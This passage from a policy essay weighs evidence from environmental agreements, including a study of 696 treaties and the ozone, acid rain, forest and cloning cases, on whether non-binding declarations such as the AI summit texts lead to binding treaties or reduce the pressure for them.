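To judge whether declarations help, the 8 percent must be compared with the success rate on issues without declarations. In the example, the other 20 treaties had no earlier declaration. If they came from 1,000 issues without declarations, the success rate there was 2 percent, and issues with declarations were four times as likely to produce a treaty. If they came from only 250, the rate was also 8 percent, and issues with declarations were no more likely to produce a treaty. Even a higher rate would not prove that declarations cause treaties, because governments may make declarations mainly on issues they already want to settle.

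How often treaties follow non-binding declarations is unknown, because nobody keeps a complete list of the declarations. Bradley and colleagues had to build their own databases to study non-binding agreements in the United States alone. The eight historical cases compared here cannot be used to estimate the rate either, because four were chosen as examples of success and the other four as counterexamples.

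Some declarations are also recent. In the five cases where a binding text followed, it took between three and 18 years. The Bletchley declaration is three years old, so the lack of an AI treaty so far is only weak evidence that none will follow. The lack of a forest treaty after 34 years is much stronger evidence.

### A study of 696 environmental agreements

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched all 696 international environmental agreements they could find, rather than only successes, for "aspirational goals". They define these as long-term policy objectives that are specific enough to serve as targets, ambitious enough to be costly and out of reach in the short term, and not legally binding.

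A challenging objective appeared in 371 of the agreements, or 53 percent. Benveniste and colleagues excluded 145 of these as too vague and 22 as unambitious, which left 204. Of those, 111 also set binding technical targets to the same end, which could have caused any later change in policy. The remaining 93 agreements, 13 percent of the total, relied on aspirational goals alone. They fell into 18 groups of related treaties. The researchers set aside small local problems and studied eight groups, containing 80 treaties.

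They then asked whether governments had made costly changes in policy after adopting the goal, and whether the goal could have contributed.

| Group of treaties | Costly change afterward? | Could the goal have contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate before Paris | No | No |
| Ocean fisheries | No | No |
| Smoke haze in Southeast Asia | No | No |
| Desertification | No | No |
| Plant pests | Little | At most modestly |
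| Oil pollution from ships | Yes | Unlikely |
| Acid rain | Yes | Marginally |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Possibly |

A change that follows a goal may have another cause. In 1973 governments adopted the goal of ending deliberate oil pollution from ships, and five years later they required expensive equipment on tankers. But negotiators hardly mentioned the goal, and President Jimmy Carter had threatened to impose even stricter standards on every tanker entering American ports.

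Most western European governments had already decided to cut the emissions that cause acid rain, and Britain is the only one that may have changed its policy partly because of the goal. Its position softened in the late 1980s, but at that time environmental parties were also winning votes, the science had become clearer, and North Sea gas offered an alternative to coal.

The ozone case is stronger. The preamble to the Montreal Protocol set a goal of eventually eliminating ozone-depleting substances, which went beyond the treaty's binding cuts. In December 1987 Britain opposed a target for phasing out CFCs, but in March 1989 it hosted a conference at which countries agreed on that aim. In the meantime, campaigners called for boycotts of spray cans. But scientists also reported that ozone was disappearing faster than their models predicted, so Britain might have changed its position without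 the goal.

In both cases, a large coalition had formed first, and any effect came from encouraging supporters in countries that were already willing or from helping campaigners press undecided governments. Benveniste and colleagues also tested the idea that a goal gives governments credible information about what other governments want, and found no support for it in the cases of acid rain, ozone or oil pollution. This finding bears most directly on AI declarations, because anyone who treats a signature as a signal assumes that it carries such information.

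The study may understate what a precise target can do, because several of its eight goals, such as "combat desertification", are hard to call specific. The researchers also had to judge what governments would have done without the goal, and with only eight groups, a different judgment about one or two would affect the results.

The goals in the study were also part of treaties, most of which provided regular meetings and other institutions that could keep attention on them. The AI summits have fewer such institutions, so their declarations are unlikely to have more influence than the treaty goals did. The summit texts contain no target comparable to a limit on global warming, and Benveniste and colleagues would probably have excluded them as too vague. The study's results support doubts about the influence of declarations, but it measured changes in policy and did not count how often non-binding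 texts led to treaties.

Benveniste and colleagues assessed the Paris Agreement separately. Government policies in place by 2023 would reduce emissions in 2030 by about 10 billion tonnes from the 66 billion expected under the policies of 2010. National pledges would reduce them by 11 to 14 billion, but limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a further cut of 19 to 22 billion. The researchers think it is too soon to say how much of the change is due to the 1.5°C goal. Campaigners and companies have used the goal widely since a major scientific report in 2018, but the goal does not show how much any one country should cut.

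### Whether declarations relieve the pressure for a treaty

A declaration could make a treaty less likely. Voters who hear that world leaders have reached an agreement on AI may think the problem is being dealt with, and governments that dislike binding rules can cite the text as proof that they have acted. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes hide a failure or deflect demands for action by creating bodies with no power to make policy. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after years of talks that produced no treaty.

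The forest and cloning cases offer some support for this argument. Governments have discussed forests at the UN for decades without producing a treaty, and the General Assembly stopped working on a cloning treaty once it had adopted its declaration. But in both cases governments were deadlocked before they wrote the declaration, so they might have had no treaty even without it. Shaffer and Pollack found cases in which states used non-binding texts against binding rules, but in most of them states were trying to undermine existing law, not to prevent a new treaty.

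Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons continued after 2019, so the guiding principles do not seem to have satisfied most governments. Having a voluntary procedure on hazardous chemicals also did not stop governments from making it binding nine years later.

Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports survey experiments on how joining the Paris Agreement would affect Americans' support for climate policies. Support for emissions controls was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined, even though the targets were voluntary. Agreements changed majority opinion most on policies with intermediate costs, and promising too much or too little could backfire.

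These results count against the idea that a voluntary commitment makes the public complacent. But the respondents judged domestic policies, so the experiments do not show whether one reduces demand for a binding treaty. The Paris Agreement was also far more prominent than any AI declaration.

Delay is a more plausible danger than complacency. The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons lets opponents of a treaty say for two more years that talks are under way, while armed forces buy more of the weapons. Chipmakers could likewise build many new factories during a long series of AI summits, which would make a later cap more expensive.

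### Comparing the eight cases

The states that mattered most had endorsed the non-binding text in three of the four successful cases (all except human rights) and in three of the four others (all except cloning). If Paris counts as a success, the figures become four of the five successful cases and two of the three others. The sample is too small and selective for this difference to mean anything. Knowing that the key states had endorsed a declaration would hardly have helped anyone predict whether a treaty would follow.

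Monitoring also does not explain well why some declarations were more effective than others. The North Sea countries published progress reports and later accepted costly rules, but governments still miss their forest targets even though satellites now measure forest loss every year. One difference is that each North Sea government had promised to cut its own pollution by about half, whereas the forest pledges set a goal for the whole world.

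How much a treaty would require governments to give up fits the outcomes better. The superpowers gave up little in space, and exporters of hazardous chemicals accepted modest burdens. Governments could ratify the human rights covenants and largely ignore them. No treaty has followed where the key states would have had to give up valuable forests or weapons. On climate, they kept control of their own targets. Cloning fits less neatly. A ban on cloned babies would have required governments to give up almost nothing, but negotiators tied it to a ban on research that some governments valued.

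The main exception is the North Sea, where governments accepted heavy spending and limits on farming. But they were a small group of neighbors, and the EU could take its members to court. A chip cap would be at least as hard on the countries that matter most, and they share no such court.
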